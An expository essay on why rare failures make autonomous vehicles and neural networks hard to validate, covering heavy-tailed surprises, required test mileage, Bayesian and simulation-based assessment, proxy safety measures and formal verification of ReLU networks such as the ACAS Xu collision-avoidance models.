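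Most combinations of road situations need no special treatment, since a car can brake for a child in much the same way whether or not there is a siren. But developers don't know in advance which combinations do need it, so they often drive the car until it fails, fix the cause and continue driving. Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may never make a car safe enough if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a large share of them are of types that each occur extremely rarely.

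Suppose the developers fix each type of surprise perfectly the first time it occurs. If type i occurs at a rate of p_i per kilometre, the expected rate of surprises that remains after n kilometres is

R(n) = Σ p_i e^(−p_i n)

Two hypothetical cars each meet one surprise every 1,000 kilometres. The first car's surprises belong to 100 types, each occurring once in 100,000 kilometres. After 10 million kilometres of testing, its developers have seen each type about 100 times and have almost certainly fixed them all. The second car's surprises belong to a million types, each occurring once in a billion kilometres. Over the same distance, the second car meets about 10,000 surprises, nearly all of different types, and fixing every one reduces the rate by only 1%. Because both cars started with the same rate of surprises, the developers could tell them apart only by how often the surprises repeated.

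Rarity also makes learning slower. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), point out that almost all driving data contain no dangerous events and so carry little information about how to handle them. If one minute of driving in a million contains such an event, a training batch of 1,000 random minutes has a 0.1% chance of including any. Most updates to the network are therefore based on no dangerous events, and the rest are erratic because they depend on single examples. Estimating the event's frequency to within about 10% takes about 100 million minutes of driving. As the car improves, its failures become rarer, so developers need still more data to improve it further.

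Developers can deliberately collect rare situations to train a network on far more of them. Waymo's 2025 dataset for end-to-end driving contains 4,021 short recordings of situations that, by Waymo's estimate, make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. But the mix of situations in such a dataset differs from that of real traffic, so a failure rate measured on it is not the failure rate on the road. The dataset also can contain only the kinds of rare situations that somebody had already recorded or thought to look for.

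### Moving to a new place

When an operator enters a new city, the conditions of use differ from the test data, which is called a distribution shift. Situations that were too rare to matter much in the old city may be routine in the new one. IDx-DR's miss rate likewise rose between the laboratory and doctors' offices.

Insurers have to set a price for driverless cars before the cars arrive in a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) analysed 648 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars over about 116 million miles in four American metropolitan areas, with more than 90% of the miles in three of them. It used a statistical model that combined each city's record with those of the others to estimate the crash rate for cities where the cars had not yet driven.

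Jang first used a standard, loose assumption about how much crash rates vary between cities and between software versions. The predicted crash rates for a new city then spanned several orders of magnitude, even with more than 100 million miles of experience elsewhere. A tighter assumption made the predictions usable, but the added precision came from the assumption, not the crash data. Jang also trained a network to measure how similar cities are, using features such as their junctions, land use and past crashes. Four cities are too few to show whether this measure improves the predictions, and Jang calculated that about twelve would be needed.

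Waymo's cars might do just as well in a new city, but four cities provide only four examples of how crash rates differ between places, however many miles the cars drive in each. The software also changes, so part of the earlier record comes from a system that is no longer on the road. Jang treats each release as a possible change in the crash rate. A runtime monitor may recognise some unfamiliar inputs, which would let the car slow down or stop.

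### Can larger models and fleets solve the problem?

Many developers expect the tail of rare situations to shrink as fleets and models grow, and larger fleets do help. According to Jang, Waymo reported passing 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026. By the formula above, driving that far would remove a little over a quarter of the example car's million types of surprise, compared with 1% after the 10 million kilometres of testing.

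Larger models could help more, because the formula treats every type as separate. A mattress, a ladder and a sofa falling off a lorry are three types if the car has to learn each one individually, but one type if it learns to avoid any large object in its path. A model that generalises like this could handle thousands of types after seeing a few. Koopman's argument is strongest where the surprises have little in common, and nobody has measured how much of the remaining tail consists of such surprises.

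Waymo researchers tested the effect of scale in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), using 500,000 hours of driving. Prediction error fell as a power law of the computing used in training, and driving in simulation also improved. This is good evidence that scale helps with driving in general, but weaker evidence that it helps in rare situations. Ordinary driving dominates the average error, which can improve a good deal while performance in the rarest situations hardly changes. A power law also has diminishing returns. If failures fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, for example, cutting them to a tenth would take a hundred times as much data.

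Software agents provide a longer record of improvement. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled about every 204 days, nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, which doubled every 207. Progress has since accelerated. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. With a constant failure rate, the 99.9% horizon is 9.4 doublings behind the 50% horizon. At the faster pace, that is less than three years, and each further nine of reliability adds another year. This is a serious argument against treating today's reliability as a permanent limit, but it depends on the trend continuing and on a constant failure rate, an assumption Ord has abandoned.

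Success rates on real work are lower and vary much more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours. Success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Length alone therefore predicts little about whether an agent will succeed at a particular job. Naam uses such company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the ways of judging success differ. But an operator extending a car's ODD risks a similar overestimate if it extrapolates from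 the conditions in which the car already does well.

### When nobody can count the failures

Part of the gap between METR's chart and real work comes from how evaluators decide whether an agent has succeeded. The tasks behind METR's figures for Mythos Preview have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The new set includes more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*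 (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research institute Epoch AI, which tried six leading models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees.

METR and Epoch could at least ask their own staff whether the work was good enough. For much of city driving, no one has settled who should judge or by what standard. Suppose two reviewers watch recordings of 10,000 encounters between an automated car and a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. One counts a failure only when the pedestrian has to step back, and finds 20. The other also counts every time the car discouraged someone from crossing, and finds 200. The car's reliability is 99.8% by the first count and 98% by the second. Another million recordings would make both figures more precise, but they would still differ because the reviewers define giving way differently. Someone has to settle that definition before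 anyone can say how reliably the car gives way.

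## How much testing would show that it is safe?

Deaths are an unusually clear measure of safety because reviewers can hardly disagree about whether a car killed a pedestrian, though they can disagree about whether it gave way to one. But deaths are also rare, so a car has to drive a very long way without causing one before anyone can conclude much about its safety.

If a car causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), the same formula as for a long task with a constant failure rate. Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below r must drive far enough that a car with a rate of r would have only a 5% chance of getting through. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

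n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100, testers need it to detect about 300 pedestrians in a row. The 95% describes how demanding the test is, not the probability that a car which passes is safe, because that also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

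### Road deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives a required distance of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

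A test that allows no deaths also rejects many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car 20% safer than human drivers has only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Even a car ten times safer than human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far cars must drive if some deaths occur. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers need to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To show that a car with death rate λ is safer than human drivers with rate H, they need

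n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

Over n miles, the car should cause (H − λ)n fewer deaths than human drivers, while the car's total typically varies by about √(λn) through chance. The formula gives the number of miles needed for the expected difference to stand out from this variation. The 1.645 limits to 5% the risk of approving a car that is no safer than human drivers, and the 0.842 limits to 20% the risk of missing a real improvement. A car that is 20% safer would need 11 billion miles of testing, during which it would kill about 99 people and human drivers would kill about 124. A car that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles, a figure they call "almost ludicrous".

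| What testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These distances are minimums, because the calculation assumes the human rate is known exactly. The American traffic death rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013, and by one estimate the true number of crashes is twice the number reported.

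Commercial fleets are now larger than the 100 cars that Kalra and Paddock assumed, and Waymo alone has passed 200 million driverless miles, so several of the distances in the table are now achievable. But a fleet of that size exists only after someone has approved it, so its mileage cannot justify the first approval.

### One failure in a billion hours

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single machine. That is about 270 times as long as one car would take to drive the 275 million miles at 25 mph. The limit is still sensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure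 in 30 years of service.

They also give a simple way to see how little a successful test proves. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the probability that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one and a 9% chance of another 10,000. Testers would have to see a billion hours without a failure before there was an even chance of a billion more.

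One of several shortcuts engineers had hoped for is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA, tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which engineers can rule out only by testing again.

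Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority answer. Modest tests of each version could justify an extreme claim about all three if the versions failed independently, but programmers' mistakes are not independent. If they were, and each version ran once a second and failed once in a million runs, two would fail together only about once in 90 million hours. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different teams get the same ones wrong. Two neural networks trained on similar pictures would probably also share weak points.

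Engineers also cannot observe the three versions together for long enough to measure their rate of joint failure. If joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a 100-year test has a 92% chance of showing none.

A good record with earlier products is useful evidence for many purposes, but it is far too weak to support a claim that a new product has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a company's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the eleventh will succeed is 11/12, or about 92%.

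The two papers show that such high reliability cannot be measured before a system is in use, but they do not show that it is impossible to achieve. American telephone switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service per year. Their owners knew this only from using large numbers of them.

### When the car or the city changes

The rule of three assumes that the system and its operating conditions stay the same and that each mile is independent of the others. None of these assumptions fully holds for automated cars.

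Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks, so each version covers 12 million miles. A car as dangerous as the average human driver has an 88% chance of covering that distance without a death. If one version does so, that is therefore almost no evidence that it is safer than people. Adding up the miles of all versions gives a larger total, but requires assuming that no update made the car worse.

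*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests a possible defence of adding the miles together. If a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, prevents most failures from causing harm, it might keep the overall rate roughly constant while developers change the networks. The paper calls this a first approximation, because a retrained network will make different mistakes and the safety system may not catch the new ones.

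Moving to a new city changes how often the car meets each kind of situation, even if the software stays the same. Results from different miles also depend on one another, because a mapping error can affect every car that passes the same junction and a snowstorm affects the whole fleet on the same day. A thousand cars driving the same sunny streets produce less information than the same mileage in more varied conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adapts the statistics to tests whose results may be linked.

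### Adding earlier evidence

By the time a car reaches public roads, its developers have reviewed the design, tested the parts and run simulations. The rule of three leaves out this evidence, but Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor expresses their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the test results.

The prior has to cover every possible failure rate, and no assessor can justify that much detail. If a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the assessor made up. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a probability θ that the car meets a demanding target ε, for instance a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. Many priors fit that probability, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result.

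Zhao and colleagues prove what that worst case looks like. When the car has driven n miles without a death, it implies that a good car only just meets the target, and that a bad car is only just worse than the required rate p, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. The assessor's confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The table applies this formula to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, with a target one hundredth as high.

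| Belief before road testing that the car meets the target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is safe enough needs a quarter of the test distance that the rule of three requires. One who starts at 50% needs almost the full distance, and one who starts out sceptical needs more than the rule requires. The Bayesian 95% also differs in meaning from the rule of three's, because it is the probability that the car is safe enough, given the assessor's starting belief.

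The saving disappears if someone dies during testing. With the same formula adapted for one death, and assuming no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, the assessor who started at 90% needs about 1.6 billion miles. In the worst case, a good car is now one that almost never kills anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that this car is bad.

The method protects against invented detail in the prior, but not against a wrong starting belief. If a developer claims 90% where 50% would be fair, the calculation will require about 200 million fewer miles of testing than it should. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this starting belief on how many similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe, but there are still very few such systems for driverless cars.

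Assessors can treat a change of conditions in a similar way. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous for the car than winter, partly because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's doubt about the comparison limits how many summer scenarios it can replace.

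An exchange rate of about eight to one is useful when tests are expensive, but it applies to a move from harder conditions to easier ones. An operator that widens a car's task usually goes the other way, from dry streets to snow or from suburbs to a city centre, so it has no good reason to believe that the new conditions are at least as easy.

### One situation at a time

A single failure rate can also hide where the failures occur, as SMIRK's overall recall did for pedestrians at the edge of the frame. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each situation, defined by conditions such as weather and light. The estimated success rate in a situation is (successes + 1) / (cases + 2), with an uncertainty of 2 / (cases + 2), which shrinks as cases accumulate. If the system gives an 80% probability of rain, the result counts as 0.8 of a case for rain and 0.2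 for dry weather.

They tried this on a network that detects people in images of American streets.

| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The overall figure looks precise and describes clear days well, but the network found only 5 of the 22 people in fog. Herd and colleagues treat this mainly as a shortage of data, and suggest either testing more in fog or keeping the car out of it. The problem is arguably more serious than a shortage of data. If detections were independent, a network with a true detection rate of 65% would do this badly less than once in 10,000 samples of 22 people. They are not quite independent, since one image can show several people,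 but the network probably does perform worse in fog.

Separate records also show how much testing remains. To show that a network misses fewer than 1% of people in fog at dawn or dusk, testers need it to detect about 300 such people without a miss. At the rate such people appear in this dataset, testers would have to record about 336,000 people to find 300. Each further condition multiplies the number of situations, and most will have very few examples. The method gives a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as one directly ahead, and never discounts old evidence. It estimates how well one component works, so it does not give a crash rate for the car.

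### Can simulation supply the missing miles?

It is easy to accumulate miles in a simulator. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. If a simulated mile counted as much as a real one, Waymo would have exceeded the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate a death rate. But most simulated miles, like most real ones, contain nothing dangerous, so developers concentrate on the parts of a drive that might be dangerous.

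In scenario-based testing, testers build a catalogue of short episodes, such as a car cutting in or a child stepping out from behind a van. They describe each episode at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes it in words ("a car cuts in"). A logical scenario adds ranges of values, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that testers can run it in a simulator or on a test track.

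Testers then measure coverage, the share of possible scenarios they have run. With 20 values each for the first car's speed, the second car's speed and the gap between them, a cut-in has 8,000 concrete versions. With ten such quantities, it has about ten trillion. Testers can't run them all, but they can make sure that every pair of values from different quantities occurs together at least once, which takes several hundred tests. These tests may still miss a crash that requires three particular values at once.

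A car can have high scenario coverage and still crash often. If it passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios, the ten it fails might occur once a century or every day. To estimate the crash rate, developers have to multiply the probability of a crash in each scenario by how often that scenario occurs on the road, then add up the results. This requires data on real traffic, and any scenario missing from the catalogue adds nothing to the estimated rate.

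### Making rare events common

Importance sampling offers a way to calculate the crash rate without waiting for rare events. The simulator generates dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality, and then gives each resulting crash a correspondingly smaller weight. If situation x has probability P(x) on the road and Q(x) in the simulator, the estimated crash rate after N runs is

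(1 / N) × Σ I(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

where the sum covers all the runs, and I(x) is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one encounter in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 1% of those cases. The true rate is one crash per million encounters, so an ordinary simulation needs about 100 million encounters to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator instead makes the car ahead brake violently in half of all encounters, it needs only 20,000, one five-thousandth as many. Each crash then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is again one in a million.

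The choice of Q matters because if the simulator rarely generates a dangerous situation, most runs will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. If the simulator never generates the situation, the estimate omits those crashes however many runs the testers add.

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues applied this idea to whole traffic scenes in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a neural network to control the surrounding cars, which mostly drove normally but sometimes made a dangerous move. Because dangerous events are rare, they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones. Importance weights then corrected for the extra danger.

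The researchers tested a real automated car on a motorway track and an urban track in Michigan. The other vehicles were virtual, and the car received their positions as data. They calculated that the method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. A speed-up of that size would reduce the 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the study measured crashes in a model of traffic, and its speed-up may not carry over to deaths on real roads. The tests also left out one of the main sources of failure, because the car did not have to detect the virtual vehicles with its own sensors.

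In 2025, Liu's group at the University of Michigan built the approach into a proposed safety assessment to be run by independent testers. They tried it on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. Autoware passed 6 of 14 set scenarios and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as human drivers. The assessment can evidently expose a poor system. A car that crashes less often than people do would be a harder test of the method, because checking the estimated crash rate would take a great deal of road data.

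### Is the simulator right?

The main objection to all simulated evidence is that a simulator contains only the hazards its makers thought of. Uber's designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross the road outside marked crossings. If the same team had written the traffic for a simulator, they might well have kept every pedestrian on the crossings, and the software would then have passed. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their own method and scenario-based testing generally have the same limitation.

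A simulator can also misrepresent the hazards it does contain. Its cameras may not reproduce low sun on a wet road. Its drivers are modelled on people reacting to other people, so they may not react to an automated car as real drivers would. It may also get the frequency of hazards wrong. If cars in a new city brake violently five times as often as in the simulator's data, the real crash rate from this cause will be five times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

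Developers check the simulator against real driving, as the new UN rules require. They run the same scenario in simulation and on a track, and compare when the car detects an obstacle, how hard it brakes and where it stops. They also compare the simulator's predictions with road data on common events, such as hard braking. A prediction made before the cars enter a new city is more convincing than one from a simulator adjusted afterwards to fit the data.

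These checks can establish that a simulator is accurate for the conditions they cover. If 30 track tests all agree with it, the rule of three supports the claim that it would disagree in fewer than 10% of similar scenarios. That is good enough for finding faults and comparing two versions of the software, but not for supporting a claim about one death in 100 million miles. The crashes that matter most may be in the remaining 10%, and agreement on ordinary braking is weak evidence about a collision that no one has staged. Simulation can therefore greatly reduce the miles developers need to find known kinds of problems, but they still have to check for unknown kinds on the road.

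### Counting something more common

Developers can also shorten testing by counting events that happen more often than deaths. Peter Bishop, a safety engineer at the consultancy Adelard, argued in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016) that crashes might be the better measure, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a car needs to drive only 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes.

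The argument works if an automated car's crashes are as likely to kill as a human driver's. In the United States in 2013, there were about 174 reported crashes for each road death. A car that had half as many crashes, each three times as likely to be fatal, would look twice as safe by crash count but kill 50% more people. This could happen if it avoided most minor bumps when parking or queueing but sometimes failed to see pedestrians, who are less protected than people in cars.

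Near-misses are more common still, and the European Commission's study found measures that distinguish dangerous driving from normal driving fairly well. But developers must observe crashes to learn how many near-misses correspond to one crash, and that ratio may change when the software changes. Some near-misses also never appear in the car's own records. If a car passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist without detecting them, nothing triggers it to brake or log the event.

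For years, test fleets reported disengagements, occasions when control passed from the software to the human driver. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports. In their later paper, Zhao and colleagues recommend using forecasts from such models to plan a test programme, but argue against using them to justify safety. The number of disengagements depends on the drivers as well as the car. If a company tells its drivers to wait a little longer before they intervene, disengagements may halve without any change to the software, and the risk to other road users may rise.

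These early indicators are more useful as warnings than as proof of safety. If near-misses double after an update, the operator has good reason to withdraw it within days, long before there are enough crashes to show a difference. But the operator can't take a halving of near-misses as proof that the car has become safer without checking whether it is just detecting fewer of them.

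## What can be proved about a neural network?

Tests and simulations show only how a system responds to inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a chosen set. Engineers describe the set, such as all inputs in which another aircraft is directly ahead, and an output that must never occur, such as advising no change of course. A program called a verifier then looks for an input in the set that produces the forbidden output. If it finds one (a counterexample), engineers can confirm it by running the network on it. Otherwise the verifier either proves that no such input exists or runs out of time.

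Proof is possible because a trained network is a fixed series of simple calculations. An analyst can work out what outputs the network can produce without understanding what its weights mean.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Suppose a network has two of them and receives a car's offset x from the centre of its lane, in metres, where positive means right. It calculates

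y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first unit responds when the car is to the right and the second when it is to the left, so y is the car's distance from the centre. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 while x is between −1 and 1.

The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit can produce. Here each unit produces a value between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first unit reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is −1, so they can't both reach 1 at once, but interval bounds don't account for this.

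Splitting the problem into cases restores the connection. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit produces 0 and the first produces at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit produces 0 and the second produces at most 1. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.

Each additional unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore try to tighten the bounds before splitting. One way is to bound each unit by a straight line instead of a number. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. Larger networks usually need both linear bounds and splitting.

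### Collision avoidance for drones

In the first substantial case, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks about ten times larger than any verified before. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers had replaced the table with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes.

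Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Engineers had tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out bad advice for inputs between the ones tested.

The Reluplex algorithm extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily lets some units break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after several repairs. Once it had split about a tenth of the units, the rest often needed no splitting. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

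| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar conditions: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (first version): never advise "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
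| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": advise "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The last counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They decided that the 35 refutations were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. The fault there was in the property, which required something the engineers did not need.

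Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They started from satisfiability, a well-known hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions, and showed how to turn any instance of it into a question about a network. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known method quickly finds one or rules one out for every network, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. This result concerns the worst case, so tools may still work well on many practical networks.

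### What the tools can do now

Verifiers have become much faster. In the latest annual competition, three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and refuting 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The main track contained 3,373 questions about networks with between a few hundred and 138 million weights. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, solved 94% of them. That figure is slightly inflated because nearly a third of the questions concerned two text classifiers with only about 4,000 weights each. Excluding those questions, the share is 91%. Results varied widely between sets of questions.

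| Networks | Property | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | The estimate responds sensibly to changes in sensor readings | 45 proved, 17 refuted, of 62 |
| A simplified object detector | It still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 proved, of 72 |
| Reading traffic signs | It still reads the sign correctly after small pixel changes | 0 proved, 36 refuted, of 45 |
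| Image classifiers, with questions chosen to be hard | The class stays the same after small pixel changes | 27 proved, 11 refuted, of 60 |
| The 138-million-weight image classifier | The class stays the same after changes to one or more pixels | 18 proved, of 18 |

The largest network was not the hardest to verify, because changing one pixel leaves most units fixed on or off, even in a huge network. Many units in a small network can switch on or off if the range of inputs is wide.

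Verifiers are software and contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples, and another gave 94. The winner gave one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months using an AI coding tool.

The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. On a set of 200 questions about image classifiers, one tool claimed to have proved every property, while the overall winner proved 123. The competition can't establish whether the extra proofs are correct, because the set's designers had removed most questions with known counterexamples. They warn that the set may not reveal faulty verifiers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers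 on networks with 206 deliberately hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in three established tools, including α,β-CROWN.

Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a result very close to a limit can change with the hardware. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their tool could not guarantee correct answers because it rounded numbers too. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to write out their proofs, which would let a separate, simpler program check them.

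### Small changes to an image

Much of this work concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust around an image if it gives the same answer for every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most δ. A proof of this is called a robustness certificate.

Certificates cover far more images than any test could. Each small colour photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, contains 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If each number may change by up to 2, a single photograph has up to 5³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

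Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of the original photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify correct answers for 66% under changes of up to 2. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 classified only 57% correctly, with 35% certified. Each certificate applies to one photograph whose correct label was already known. A car's camera constantly records new images, and the certificate does not cover them unless they are almost identical to that photograph.

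A change of 8 is barely visible, but ordinary changes in a street scene are much larger. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat, with a pixel value of 40, stands in front of a pale wall with a value of 200. If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, the values along the edge of the coat change by 160, which is 20 times the certified limit of 8. Raising the limit to 160 would add an image in which every pixel of the coat matches the wall and the pedestrian has disappeared, and no network could be right about all the images in that set. Rain, a costume or an unusual pose also changes many pixels by large amounts, in patterns that a limit on each pixel does not describe.

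Some researchers therefore define the set of images by what causes the change. One group of questions in the competition covers the images a camera would record if it moved slightly. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers that distance in a millionth of a second. Another group uses a second network to slant handwritten digits, and several tools answered all 72 questions. Those proofs cover only the slanted digits that network can generate.

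### Proofs about the whole loop

Correct advice does not guarantee a safe flight, because the aircraft moves, the network receives new inputs and the next advice may undo the last. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice would prevent collisions. A 2022 paper, cited by *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), gives its answer in its title, *Neural network compression of ACAS Xu early prototype is unsafe*, so proving separate properties of the networks had not made the whole system safe.

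To verify the whole loop, engineers start with a set of possible positions and speeds. They calculate every output the network could give, then every state the vehicle could reach, and repeat. If the vehicle always ends up inside the set where it began, it can never leave that set.

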